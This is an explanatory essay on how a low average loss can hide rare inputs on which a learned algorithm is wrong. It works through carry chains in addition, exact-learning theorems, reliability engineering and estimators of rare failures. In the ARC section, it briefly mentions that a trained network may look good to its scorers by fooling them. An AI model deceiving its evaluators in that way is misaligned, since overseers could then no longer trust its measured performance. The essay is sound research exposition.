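# Whether a low average loss can hide rare inputs on which a learned algorithm is wrong

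## What an average loss measures and how it can hide errors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers train a network by running it on examples, scoring its outputs against the correct ones, and adjusting the parameters to improve the score. Some tasks, such as adding two numbers or checking whether the brackets in a formula match, have an exact procedure. On such a task, a network can get a nearly perfect average score and still be wrong on a whole family of inputs, because those inputs rarely appear among random examples. For example, random sums almost never require a carry to travel across ten columns, so mishandling those carries barely lowers a network's average score on random sums.

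How much an average can hide is mostly a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easy once the terms are clear.

### Average loss and worst-case error

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an output is on one input. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Networks that produce text or digits usually train on *cross-entropy* instead. The network gives every possible next symbol a probability, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct symbol's probability, in units called nats. If the correct digit has a probability of 1, the loss is 0. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and an even guess among ten digits gives 2.3. A loss of 10 nats means the correct digit had a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

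The *input distribution* is the set of probabilities with which inputs turn up, in training, in testing or in use. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, set out the two quantities that matter here, which for a task with one right answer per input come to this:

average loss = the sum, over all inputs x, of P(x) × loss(x)

worst-case error = the largest loss(x) on any valid x

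Nobody can compute the first sum for a large task, so engineers estimate it from a sample. The *test error* is the share of wrong answers on fresh inputs from the distribution. If the network is fixed before the sample is drawn, the gap between the estimate and the true average typically shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size.

The average loss weights the loss on each input x by its probability P(x), while the worst-case error does not depend on P(x). As György and colleagues point out, the worst-case error equals the highest average loss that any input distribution could produce, since a distribution may put all its weight on the single worst input. A network with zero worst-case error therefore has zero average loss under every distribution. But a low average loss under one distribution does not guarantee a low worst-case error, because errors on rare inputs may add little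 to the average.

If a class of inputs has total probability p, and the network errs on a fraction e of that class and nowhere else, the average error is p × e. If the class makes up a millionth of the distribution and the network gets all of it wrong, the average error is 0.000001. For cross-entropy, the contribution is p × e × c, where c is the loss on one error in nats. In principle c has no upper limit, but it grows only logarithmically as the probability given to the right answer shrinks, so even confident mistakes on such a rare class won't show up in the average. For the class to add even 0.01 nats, each mistake would need a loss of 10,000 nats, which means a probability on the right answer with more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point.

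A low average loss does limit how often a network can be wrong. A network that outputs its most probable symbol can err only where it gave the right symbol a probability of one half or less, and the loss in each such case is at least 0.69 nats. A true average loss of 0.00001 nats therefore caps the error rate at about 0.0000145 per symbol on the distribution over which the loss is averaged. But the network could still be wrong on every symbol in a class that makes up less than 0.0000145 of that distribution.

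### Learning an algorithm

An average is a sensible target for most of what networks do, such as recognizing cats, because nobody has a definition of "cat" that settles every possible photograph. Addition is different because every pair of numbers has one correct sum. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) drew this contrast in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. They wrote that low error on a particular distribution seems unsatisfying for simple algorithms, since a good enough learner ought to arrive at the "true" algorithm, which is right on all conceivable inputs. György and colleagues add that an average rate of correctness is meaningful only relative to a distribution that matches eventual use, and such a distribution may not be available for a procedure meant to be general.

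In the strict sense, a network has learned addition if its procedure gives the correct sum on every valid input. The procedure need not be the one taught in school. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) analyzes small networks that write the answer from left to right, so they must work out the carries before writing the first digit. This is a valid way to add if it works for every carry.

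Two procedures can also be nearly impossible to tell apart by their outputs. György and colleagues give the example of two rules for comparing binary numbers of equal length. One tests whether the left number is greater than the right, and the other tests whether it is greater than or equal to the right. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for two random 50-digit binary numbers with probability 2^-50, less than one in a quadrillion.

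### Columns, carries and chains

Column addition starts at the right. In 147 + 255, the units give 7 + 5 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 402.

How a column handles carries depends only on the sum of its two digits. If they sum to 10 or more, the column always sends a carry to the left. If they sum to 8 or less, it never does. If they sum to exactly 9, it sends one only if it receives one from the right. *Cascade-free sequences, dispersion index, and state avoidance for stateful digit-wise operations* (Moj, 2026) counts the digit pairs of each kind for any base. In base 10, 45 of the 100 pairs always send a carry, 45 never do, and 10 pass on an incoming carry, so for random digits the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

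If a carry enters a column with probability q, one leaves it with probability 0.45 + 0.10q. No carry enters the rightmost column, so the probabilities of a carry leaving each column, from right to left, are 0.45, 0.495, 0.4995 and so on, approaching 0.5. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) gives the general result, building on work by John Holte. The limit is one half in every base.

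Although carries are common, long *carry chains* are rare. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) defines a chain as a run of neighbouring columns in which the rightmost generates a carry and all the others pass it along. A run of columns that all carry can therefore contain several chains. In the binary sum 0101 + 1111, every column carries, but two of them generate their own carry, so there are two chains of length two and none of length four. In decimal, starting from a typical column, ten carries in a row have a probability of about 0.0023, while a single chain at least ten columns long has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1^9, under one in two billion.

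Long carry chains are less rare in binary, because half of all digit pairs pass a carry on. A chain of length k or more has probability 1/2^(k+1) at a given place. Computer designers have studied the longest chain in a sum since 1946, because its length determines the speed of some adding circuits. The average length of the longest chain is close to the base-2 logarithm of the number of digits. For two random numbers of 1,024 binary digits, it is a little over nine columns, though a carry could in principle run through all 1,024.

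*Parity*, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, behaves differently because flipping any single bit flips the answer. If the bits are random, a rule that ignores even one of them is wrong half the time, so its average loss is high. But if one bit is 1 in only one of every ten thousand strings, a rule that ignores just that bit is wrong only once in ten thousand. Whether a shortcut stays hidden therefore depends on the input distribution as well as the task. Both tasks occur in binary addition, where each digit of the sum is the parity of the two digits in its column and the incoming carry, so one wrong carry always produces a wrong digit.

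### A rule that uses only a few columns

A rule for addition could be correct except that it finds the carry into a column using only the L columns immediately to the right. Usually the digits in at least one of those columns sum to something other than 9, which is enough to determine the carry. If the digits in all L columns sum to 9, the rule sets the carry to 0.

With L = 3, the rule gets 24,447 + 35,555 wrong. The units sum to 12 and generate a carry. The tens, hundreds and thousands each sum to 9 and pass the carry on, so the correct answer is 60,002. For the leftmost digit, the rule uses only the three columns to its right. Since these all sum to 9, it sets the carry to 0 and writes 5 instead of 6. It gets every other digit right, so its answer is 50,002.

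This error occurs when each of the L columns sums to 9, which has probability 10^-L, and a carry arrives from beyond them, which has probability of about 0.5 regardless of the digits in those columns. The error rate per output digit is therefore about 0.5 × 10^-L. The table also gives the average loss, assuming a loss of 10 nats for each wrong digit and zero for each correct one, and the share of sums of two random 20-digit numbers with at least one wrong digit.

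| L | Error rate per digit | Average loss (nats per digit) | 20-digit sums with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.76% |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.072% |
| 5 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | 0.0068% |
| 6 | 0.0000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00063% |

(The 60% follows from a recurrence in Moj for sums in which no carry ever enters a column of 9; the same reasoning extends to larger L.)

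A column for worst-case error would show 1 in every row, because anyone who knows the rule can construct a sum that it gets wrong. The sum needs one column that generates a carry, followed by L columns whose digits sum to 9. Such sums are harder to find by random sampling. At L = 6, a test on 10,000 random 20-digit sums finds no failures about 94 times in 100, which is why the statistics of failure-free tests matter so much for rare errors.

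The fixed loss of 10 nats for each error is a simplification, and it probably makes the average loss seem better at revealing errors than it is. When all L columns sum to 9, a carry is as likely as not. A network that sees only those columns minimizes its cross-entropy by splitting its probability evenly between the two possible digits, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats each time. At L = 3 the average loss is then about 0.0007, roughly a seventh of the figure in the table. The error rate is unchanged because the network still picks the wrong digit half the time. The loss can therefore fall sevenfold during training with no gain in correct answers.

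A measured loss can also mislead because the data used to compute it contained too few failures. Quirke and colleagues list the training loss of their networks beside the number of failures per million addition questions. One network for 11-digit numbers has a loss of 0.000000008 and 2 failures per million. These figures cannot both describe the same distribution of questions. Each answer has 13 symbols, counting the sign, and each failure adds at least 0.69 nats of loss on one of them (assuming the network outputs its most probable digit). An error rate of 2 per million therefore implies an average loss of at least 0.0000001, about 13 times the loss in the table. The sums used to compute the loss must have had a lower rate of failures than the test questions, even though the researchers had made long carries more common in the training data.

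Real language models have behaved much like the L = 1 rule. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, three openly available models from 2023 and 2024. They proposed that each model considers one further column when it writes a digit, and picks the carry at random if that column sums to 9. They give 147 + 255 as an example of a sum on which this fails. They calculated that such a rule would get the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4% of the time, close to what they measured for Gemma (97.1% and 98.0%, depending on the prompt) and Mistral (94.6% and 97.5%). This match is weaker than it looks, because the calculation treats the 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Random digits sum to 9 a tenth of the time, which would put the rule at 95%, and Gemma did better than that. Stronger evidence comes from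 their tests on five sets of 100 sums, each built around one carry pattern. Gemma and Mistral did poorly on the first digit in the two sets where the middle column sums to 9, and did well in the other three.

### Systematic and sporadic errors

An error is *systematic* if it occurs on every input, or nearly every input, in a class that one can describe. For example, the limited rule above always fails when L columns of 9 follow an incoming carry. An error is *sporadic* if it occurs irregularly and no known class of inputs predicts it. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) used "sporadic" for subtle, unpredictable failures of a network's internal algorithms. It counted any accuracy below 100% as a reasoning error, partly because small errors grow when a computation repeats a step many times.

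The word "known" matters in that definition because an error that looks sporadic today may turn out to belong to a class once somebody finds the right description.

Many actual errors fall in between. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 for just the answers to random sums of up to 100 digits. Most mistakes were of two types. In a misalignment, the model in effect shifts one number sideways before adding. In a close-carry error, it carries from a column that sums to 9 or fails to carry from one that sums to 10. Together these accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

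Close-carry errors therefore occur in a describable class of columns, those where the sum falls right at the boundary, but within that class the failures look random. Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 close carries, fitted a single error probability p to each model, and checked where the first mistake fell. The positions often matched what independent errors would produce, though not perfectly, and several models were less likely to err at the last close carry. If the errors are independent, a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 86% when p is 1% and n is 15.

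Sporadic errors spread over all inputs show up in a random sample at their true rate, so the sample's error rate predicts the rate in the next batch fairly well. A systematic error on a rare class of inputs can be absent from the sample and still recur every time a user needs that class. But because the error is reproducible, a single example may be enough for an investigator to find the rest.

### Rare inputs and inputs from outside

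A class of inputs can be missing from a test for two reasons. It may be possible under the test distribution but too improbable to appear in the sample. The average loss over the test distribution then includes the class with a tiny weight, and a large enough sample would eventually include it. Or the class may have probability zero, as 30-digit sums do when every test number has 20 digits, in which case no sample of any size will include it.

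Liu and colleagues tested networks on inputs that were possible but improbable in training. The networks read strings of instructions to write, ignore or read back a single bit. Any valid string could occur in training, but 80% of the instructions were "ignore", so the chance that 50 given instructions in a row were all "ignore" was 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. One test set drew from the same possible strings but raised the share of "ignore" to 98%, which increased that chance to 36%.

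Longer numbers are the standard example of inputs from outside the training distribution. Price and colleagues trained a network called the Neural GPU on 20-digit numbers, so their training data could not have included a carry across 30 columns, however many examples they drew. Failures on longer numbers are also harder to explain, because length and carries increase together. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that almost all failures on 20-digit sums, which were longer than the training sums, involved at least three carries, two of them consecutive. But a random 20-digit sum has about ten carries, so nearly every such sum fits that description, and the count alone cannot show that carries caused the failures.

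Which inputs are rare depends on where the additions come from. Among random pairs of six-digit numbers, a carry generated in the units column passes through all the remaining columns about 4.5 times in a million. But a counter that goes up by one at a time must compute 999,999 + 1, which requires such a carry, every time it counts to a million.

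## Four views on what a low average loss shows

A network that has learned addition and one that looks only six columns to the right can both score nearly perfectly on random sums, so the score doesn't show which one training produced. Researchers draw different lessons from this. Some conclude that training has the wrong goal, and others that the training data is missing some cases. Reliability engineers ask how often the system will fail in use. A fourth group doubts that anyone can make claims about untested inputs without knowing how the network computes its answers. Some researchers hold parts of two of these views.

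### Correctness on every input

The argument for changing the goal applies only to tasks with exact rules, such as arithmetic and logic. György and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to demand full correctness on these tasks because conventional rule-based programs already achieve it.

Statistical learning, the standard theory of training on examples, guarantees good average performance on inputs that resemble the training inputs. But György and colleagues argue that the developer of a general-purpose system doesn't know what inputs it will get, and so has to aim for a system that is right on all of them. They call this goal *exact learning*, a term from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s. They think developers already want it, because when a model fails a new benchmark, its developers add data, retrain it and look for the next failure. Developers who cared only about the average over the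 original training distribution would have no reason to do this.

György and colleagues accept that letting the network pass a sum to a calculator works when the problem is written in symbols. When it is written in ordinary language, a learned component has to translate it first, and that component must be flawless, because a bad translation produces a correct answer to the wrong question.

György and colleagues also concede that current methods might reach exactness if developers keep adding the examples that expose failures until the data determine the rule, or might remove enough mistakes for most practical purposes. They acknowledge that checking for exactness is very hard. A brute-force check of a network that compares two 50-digit binary numbers would need 2^100 runs. They reply that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could cause a catastrophe, and that aiming for exactness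 can guide the design of learning methods before anyone can verify success.

However, if answers count only as right or wrong, the worst-case criterion can't help an engineer choose between two imperfect networks. The worst-case error is 1 whether a network fails on one sum in a quadrillion or on all of them. There would also be much less reason to adopt a new goal if ordinary training regularly produced networks that someone could show to be free of errors.

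### Gaps that training can fill

People who train small networks on arithmetic and memory tasks often start from what the network could compute. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs only two layers to represent a perfect solution to their one-bit memory task. The errors on that task therefore occur because training didn't find the right parameters, not because the design can't represent the solution. The most likely cause is the data. If a kind of carry occurs in one in a billion sums, a training set of a million sums will contain 0.001 examples of it on average, so the network will probably have none to learn from. If the trainer raises the share of such sums to 1%, the training set will contain 10,000 examples.

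The format of the numbers is another possible cause. If a network writes the units digit first, rather than the leading digit, each digit depends only on its own column and one carry from the column before, so a long chain of carries repeats the same small step. The network may also be too small for the computation.

On this view, a low average loss with rare errors shows that training is incomplete. The network has learned what its data taught, and the remedy is to teach it the rest. This view is attractive because it is easy to test. Its weakness is the assumption that training will find a rule if the network can represent it. György and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and others in which transformers had the capacity to solve simple logic problems and scored perfectly on new examples from the training distribution, yet fell to chance level on a different distribution. Liu and colleagues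 themselves call whether networks learn what they can represent an "extremely subtle" question.

Their own results also pose a problem for the view. None of their remedies brought the transformers' errors to exactly zero, while an LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, made no errors. The LSTM learned from the same distribution, so the rarity of the hard sequences can't fully explain the transformers' errors.

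A trainer also has to know which cases are missing. Anyone can describe and generate long carries, but sporadic errors fit no description that a trainer could use to generate examples. It would count against the view if a class of errors persisted in a large enough network after training on plenty of examples of it, or if new rare classes kept appearing as trainers dealt with the old ones. György and colleagues see the second pattern in language models, where newer models often fix the reported problems and people then find new ones of the same kind.

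### The failure rate in use

Engineers who assess software for aircraft and nuclear plants have faced a version of this problem for decades, and they state a program's reliability as a probability. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) addresses the objection that chance has no role in whether a program fails. A program that fails once on a particular input, in a particular state, will fail there every time until somebody removes the fault, so it seems that the program is either correct or incorrect.

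Littlewood and Strigini accept the first part but deny that it settles the question. Nobody can predict all the inputs a program will receive, and nobody knows where its remaining faults are, because engineers could fix any fault they knew about. Users therefore can't predict when the program will fail, and only a probability can express how far to trust it. The same reasoning applies to a trained network. The six-column rule always fails on the same sums, but a user who adds random numbers encounters those sums by chance.

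The acceptable probability of failure depends on how much harm a failure would do. Littlewood and Strigini report that some nuclear protection systems are allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands, while airliner flight control is usually required to have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same kinds of measure to neural networks. On this view, a low average loss is real but incomplete evidence, and the importance of a rare class of errors depends on how often users will meet it and how much harm each error does.

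Recent work on language models adds the problem of scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so testers may never see a failure that happens daily in use. In the running example of Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, two thousand trials typically produce no failure. That result puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't estimate it, and can't show whether extra safety training made the failure rarer. Observing one failure isn't enough either, because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes, finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. In exact learning, however, a single counterexample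 is enough to show that the learned algorithm is wrong. Several of these researchers have built estimators for failures too rare to count directly.

In the reliability tradition, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) insist in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to test in one environment and predict reliability in another. Engineers call the pattern of use the *operational profile*, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) argues that assessments of neural networks should model it explicitly. Software also lacks the continuity that lets other engineers generalize from one test to similar cases. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine, but a program that adds one pair of numbers correctly may fail on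 the next pair.

Testing alone can't support the strictest requirements either. In the 1993 analysis, someone who starts with no other knowledge and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. It would count against the whole approach if testers repeatedly matched the operational profile with care and the failure rates they measured still didn't predict the rates in use.

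### An account of the mechanism

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, objects to inferring an algorithm's behaviour on untested inputs from its behaviour on tested ones. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of ARC gives the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This includes never concluding from a low loss on 100 random inputs that the average loss is low.

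ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) grants that random samples are very probably representative. Its objection is that a consistently good score on a sample implies that there is some reason for the score but doesn't reveal the reason. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, argues in *returning to arc* (2026) that if we don't understand why a network works, we have no idea which changes to its inputs might cause it to stop working.

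ARC prefers to derive the error rate from the network's structure. In one of its examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10^-18. Finding such a case by direct sampling would take about 10^18 trials, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million. Calculating the error rate of the limited addition rule from the rule and the digit probabilities, without any testing, is a small example of the same method. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be too complex for people to follow, and wants an algorithm to read them.

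Winer also gives a reason to suspect the network more than the world. Training has strongly optimized the network's parameters to look good to the people who score it, quite possibly by fooling them, and nothing has optimized nature to do that. He is therefore willing to learn the input distribution from samples, provided that the analysis of the network doesn't depend on them.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a proof that a network's accuracy is at least some stated number. The simplest way to prove this is to run the network on every input. A shorter proof has to treat many inputs together, so the prover needs to know what the network uses and what it ignores. The prover must assume that anything left unexplained reduces accuracy as much as it could. Gross and colleagues name as a key challenge that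 the errors assumed for small unexplained parts can compound across the network until the guarantee is useless.

Their proofs also concern *average* accuracy. A network with a guarantee of 99.9% could still mishandle every long carry. But the method extends to other input distributions, so one could in principle try to prove a network's accuracy on long carries alone.

Littlewood and Strigini raised a broader doubt about proofs in 1993, arguing that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that the description may not match reality. This matters a great deal for a claim such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe", but less for a network that adds numbers, since its parameters are known and addition has an exact definition. Winer concedes that ARC has spent very little time recently on how to define the behaviour it wants.

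He also concedes that "mechanistic", ARC's word for the kind of estimate it prefers, has no clear definition. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that ARC has not managed to fully understand one of its own test networks, which has only 432 parameters. Christiano divides the programme into two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the bet is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Winer says it will be "a huge red flag" if ARC still can't explain small examples.

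### Where the views part

György and colleagues' view of whether examples can identify the rule is closer to that of the people who train arithmetic networks than it may seem. Their sample-size theorems concern random examples, but they also describe teachers who know the rule and choose examples to suit the learner. A trainer who adds sums with long carries to the data is such a teacher. Choosing examples this way is harder when nobody has listed the rule's difficult inputs.

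A falling error rate doesn't show whether the errors will eventually disappear. If they do, ordinary training will have produced an exact algorithm. If the rate keeps falling but never reaches zero, the number of wrong answers also depends on how much the algorithm is used. For example, when the error rate drops tenfold while use grows a hundredfold, the number of wrong answers grows tenfold.

Researchers also disagree about whether to look for errors by running the network or by examining its parameters. ARC does not trust tests to detect events too rare to appear in them. But inspecting the parameters is not guaranteed to work either. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Winer accepts that inspecting a finished network would be hopeless in that worst case,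 which is why ARC wants to record structure as it forms during training. Nobody trains a network in order to scramble it, so the usual case may be very different.

The last dispute is about whether inputs in deployment follow the test distribution. Jones and colleagues assume for their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, while György and colleagues doubt that a general procedure has a known distribution of use. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study tiny probabilities because a shift in the distribution can make the worst cases much more likely.

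Addition shows how large that effect can be. On random 20-digit sums, the six-column rule gives about six wrong answers in a million. Suppose a bookkeeper uses it to check that two parts of a budget add up to 10,000,000, as in 3,482,917 + 6,517,083. The units sum to 10 and every other column sums to 9, so the rule misses the final carry and gives the answer 0. If the bookkeeper splits the budget at random into two whole numbers, the rule makes this error nine times in ten.

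## Whether examples can single out the right algorithm

The six-column rule and true addition give the same answer on all but about six in a million random 20-digit sums. A learner trained only on sums and their answers can arrive at true addition either because its data include one of the exceptions or because something in the learner itself favours the right rule.

### Low error and the right rule

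György and colleagues use linear classifiers to show how far low error can be from exact learning. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose one such classifier labels n random examples with d inputs each, and the learner picks any linear classifier that fits them all. The learner's error rate on new examples from the same distribution is very probably at most d/n, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Ignoring those factors, 100 inputs and a million examples give an error rate of at most one in 10,000. This holds for every input distribution, even though 100 binary inputs have 2^100 possible settings.

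Exact learning requires finding the rule itself, which can take far more data. György and colleagues prove that if two rules disagree on inputs with total probability q, then with fewer than 1/(2q) random examples, every learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on at least one of the two rules.

The chance that n random examples all miss the disagreement set is (1 − q)^n, which is at least 1 − nq. If n is below 1/(2q), that chance is more than one half. When every example misses, both rules produce identical training data, so the learner gives the same answer under either rule, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. The learner's probabilities of failing under the two rules therefore add up to at least one half, so the larger is at least a quarter.

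The two comparison rules from earlier, "at least as large as" and "larger than", differ only on ties, which have probability 2^-m for two random m-bit numbers. With m = 20, a tie occurs on average once in 1,048,576 pairs, so the theorem applies to any sample of fewer than 524,288 examples. Many training sets are larger than that. With m = 50, the threshold rises to 2^49, or about 563 trillion examples, and the chance that a billion random pairs include a tie is less than one in a million.

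The task is otherwise easy. Both rules are linear classifiers, each outputs yes on about half the inputs, and every input can appear under the uniform distribution.

The same calculation works for carries. On random 20-digit decimal sums, the threshold for telling the six-column rule from true addition is about 80,000 examples. For a rule that looks ten columns back, it is about 1.1 billion.

### Symmetry, slow training and cross-entropy

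The theorem has a loophole, because a learner that ignores its data and always returns "at least as large as" gets that task right without any examples. György and colleagues close it for learners with certain symmetries, a group that includes most neural networks.

The initialization of a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, favors no input position and neither of the labels yes and no. Swapping the two numbers in every example and also swapping the labels turns "at least as large as" into "larger than", so the network has the same chance of success on both rules. Since it fails on one of them at least a quarter of the time, it fails on both that often. Transformers distinguish positions, but their initialization favors neither of the symbols 0 and 1. Swapping those symbols reverses the order of any two numbers, so a similar argument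 applies.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, can be slow to reach the right rule even when the examples guarantee that it eventually will. It changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, it approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples makes this classifier match the rule everywhere. For two 50-bit numbers, that is at most 202 examples instead of trillions. But in their simulations on small sets with this guarantee, they needed an exponential time axis to show when training became exact.

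Cross-entropy can also move a network away from a correct rule. The loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so even after the network gets every example right, training continues to move the boundary toward the maximum-margin one. That boundary may be wrong on some inputs unless someone has chosen the examples carefully. György and colleagues cite an experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's parameters to solve a logic task exactly and then trained it on examples of that task. The training destroyed the exact solution. György and colleagues think a loss that counted only right and wrong answers would have preserved it, but such a loss is very hard to minimize.

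### Choosing examples and asking questions

The comparison task needs many examples mainly because they are drawn at random. A teacher who knows that ties matter can supply one immediately. But which set of examples works well depends on the learner as well as the rule. György and colleagues expect a multilayer perceptron to do very poorly with the few examples that suffice for a maximum-margin classifier, and they say that more powerful learners need larger sets.

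In Dana Angluin's model of exact learning, the learner can ask a teacher questions. In a *membership query*, the learner names an input and asks for its correct label. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms the rule or gives an input on which it fails. A single membership query can distinguish the two comparison rules, but only if the learner chooses a tie as the input. With an equivalence query, the learner doesn't have to choose the right input, because the teacher finds the counterexample.

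For addition, a calculator can answer any membership query. An equivalence query about a trained network is much harder, because a confirmation requires either a proof or a check of every input. (Investigators also use both kinds of query to extract a small automaton from a trained network.)

György and colleagues suggest making this check more manageable by testing on several deliberately different distributions, using access to the network's internals to search for failures, and designing networks that are easier to certify.

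They also use examples to assess the proposal to leave the reasoning to a symbolic program such as a calculator. In chess, where the inputs are already symbolic, a learned component only guides the search, so its mistakes slow the search but never produce a wrong answer. Problems in ordinary language need a learned translator, and the one they cite correctly translated 76% of familiar kinds of problems into formal mathematics, but only 46% of other kinds. This is strong evidence that adding a calculator isn't enough, though it comes from one system at one time.

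### A preference for low-degree rules

The theorem guarantees that a learner fails on at least one of two rules, but the learner may happen to be biased towards the right one. People often hope that networks tend to learn simple rules and that the true algorithm is the simplest one that fits the examples. Whether this works depends on what "simple" means.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained networks on every input except those in a chosen region, then tested them on that region. They wrote each bit as +1 or −1, so the parity of a set of bits is their product, which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1. Any rule on such bits can be written as a sum of products, and its *degree* is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one product.

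In one experiment, the correct answer was the product of the first two of 15 bits, x₀x₁, and the training data never had both equal to −1. The formula x₀ + x₁ − 1 fits that data equally well, because both formulas give 1 when the two bits are +1 and −1 when exactly one of them is −1. On the missing inputs, x₀x₁ is 1 and x₀ + x₁ − 1 is −3. A transformer learned something very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, which has degree 1 instead of 2.

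Abbe and colleagues prove that this preference exists in networks where only the last layer is trained, for rules that depend on a few bits out of many, and in some simple linear networks. The preference was weaker in multilayer perceptrons, which learned a mixture of the two formulas.

The preference is harmful for parity. If the training strings never contain more than r bits equal to −1, some formula of degree r or less fits them all. With 15 bits and r = 6, that formula's average squared error over all strings is above nine million by the theorem, although every correct answer is 1 or −1. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that if later positions hold a constant value throughout training, the lowest-degree formula does not use them, so it fails on any longer task that depends on them.

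Long carries have the same problem. In binary addition, the carry out of a column is the majority of its two digits and the incoming carry. Written as a polynomial in the digits, the carry out of n columns includes a product of all 2n digits. If even one combination of those digits is missing from the data, another polynomial fits the rest without that product. A learner that strictly prefers low degree will choose that polynomial and get the missing case wrong. This follows from the algebra, but real networks that add one digit at a time may behave differently.

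The preference for low-degree rules sometimes disappears. When a string contained only the four bits of a parity task, and one of them was always +1 in training, a transformer nearly recovered the true rule. Adding a few irrelevant bits brought the low-degree answer back. The preference also weakened for some bit positions when Abbe and colleagues used a transformer that reads from left to right and has no position labels. These exceptions are a reason not to treat this preference as a law for all networks, but a trainer can't rely on them much.

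### A preference for short descriptions

Abbe and colleagues suggest that *minimum description length*, or MDL, may often suit reasoning tasks better. MDL adds the bits needed to describe the network to the bits needed to describe the training data using the network. The first number rises with every unit, connection and complicated weight, and the second is the cross-entropy loss in bits.

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) used this score to evolve small networks that read a sequence step by step and keep values in memory. The search randomly changed thousands of networks and kept those with better scores. For addition, the networks read two binary numbers one column at a time, starting from the units. The larger training set contained 400 pairs of numbers up to 20.

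The winning network is small enough to describe in full. One unit adds the two digits and the carry from the previous column. A second unit halves that total and rounds down to get the new carry. The output digit is the total minus twice the new carry. For example, if both digits are 1 and the carry is 1, the total is 3, the new carry is 1 and the output digit is 1. Because this step is correct at every column, Lan and colleagues could prove by induction that the network adds integers of any length. The best conventional recurrent network scored 79.4% on their test pairs.

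This is good evidence that the right preference among algorithms can replace rare examples. No number up to 20 has more than five binary digits, so the data could not rule out a network that drops a carry after six columns. But such a network needs extra parts to track how far the carry has travelled, and MDL penalises the added description length. For the same reason, MDL favours the true rule for parity, which needs only one bit of memory however long the string is.

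The researchers also made the true rule easier to find by feeding in the columns in the convenient order and including rounding down among the available operations, which added four bits to a rule's description. With other building blocks, the true rule might not have been the shortest. MDL also does little to determine how a rule should handle ties, since "at least as large as" and "larger than" take about equally long to describe.

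Standard penalties on large weights are a poor substitute for MDL. *L1 regularization* penalizes the sizes of the weights and *L2 regularization* penalizes their squares, but a small weight can still hold a lot of information in its decimal places. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) found that the correct solution to one simple formal language is an optimum of the MDL objective but not of the usual training objectives, with or without these penalties.

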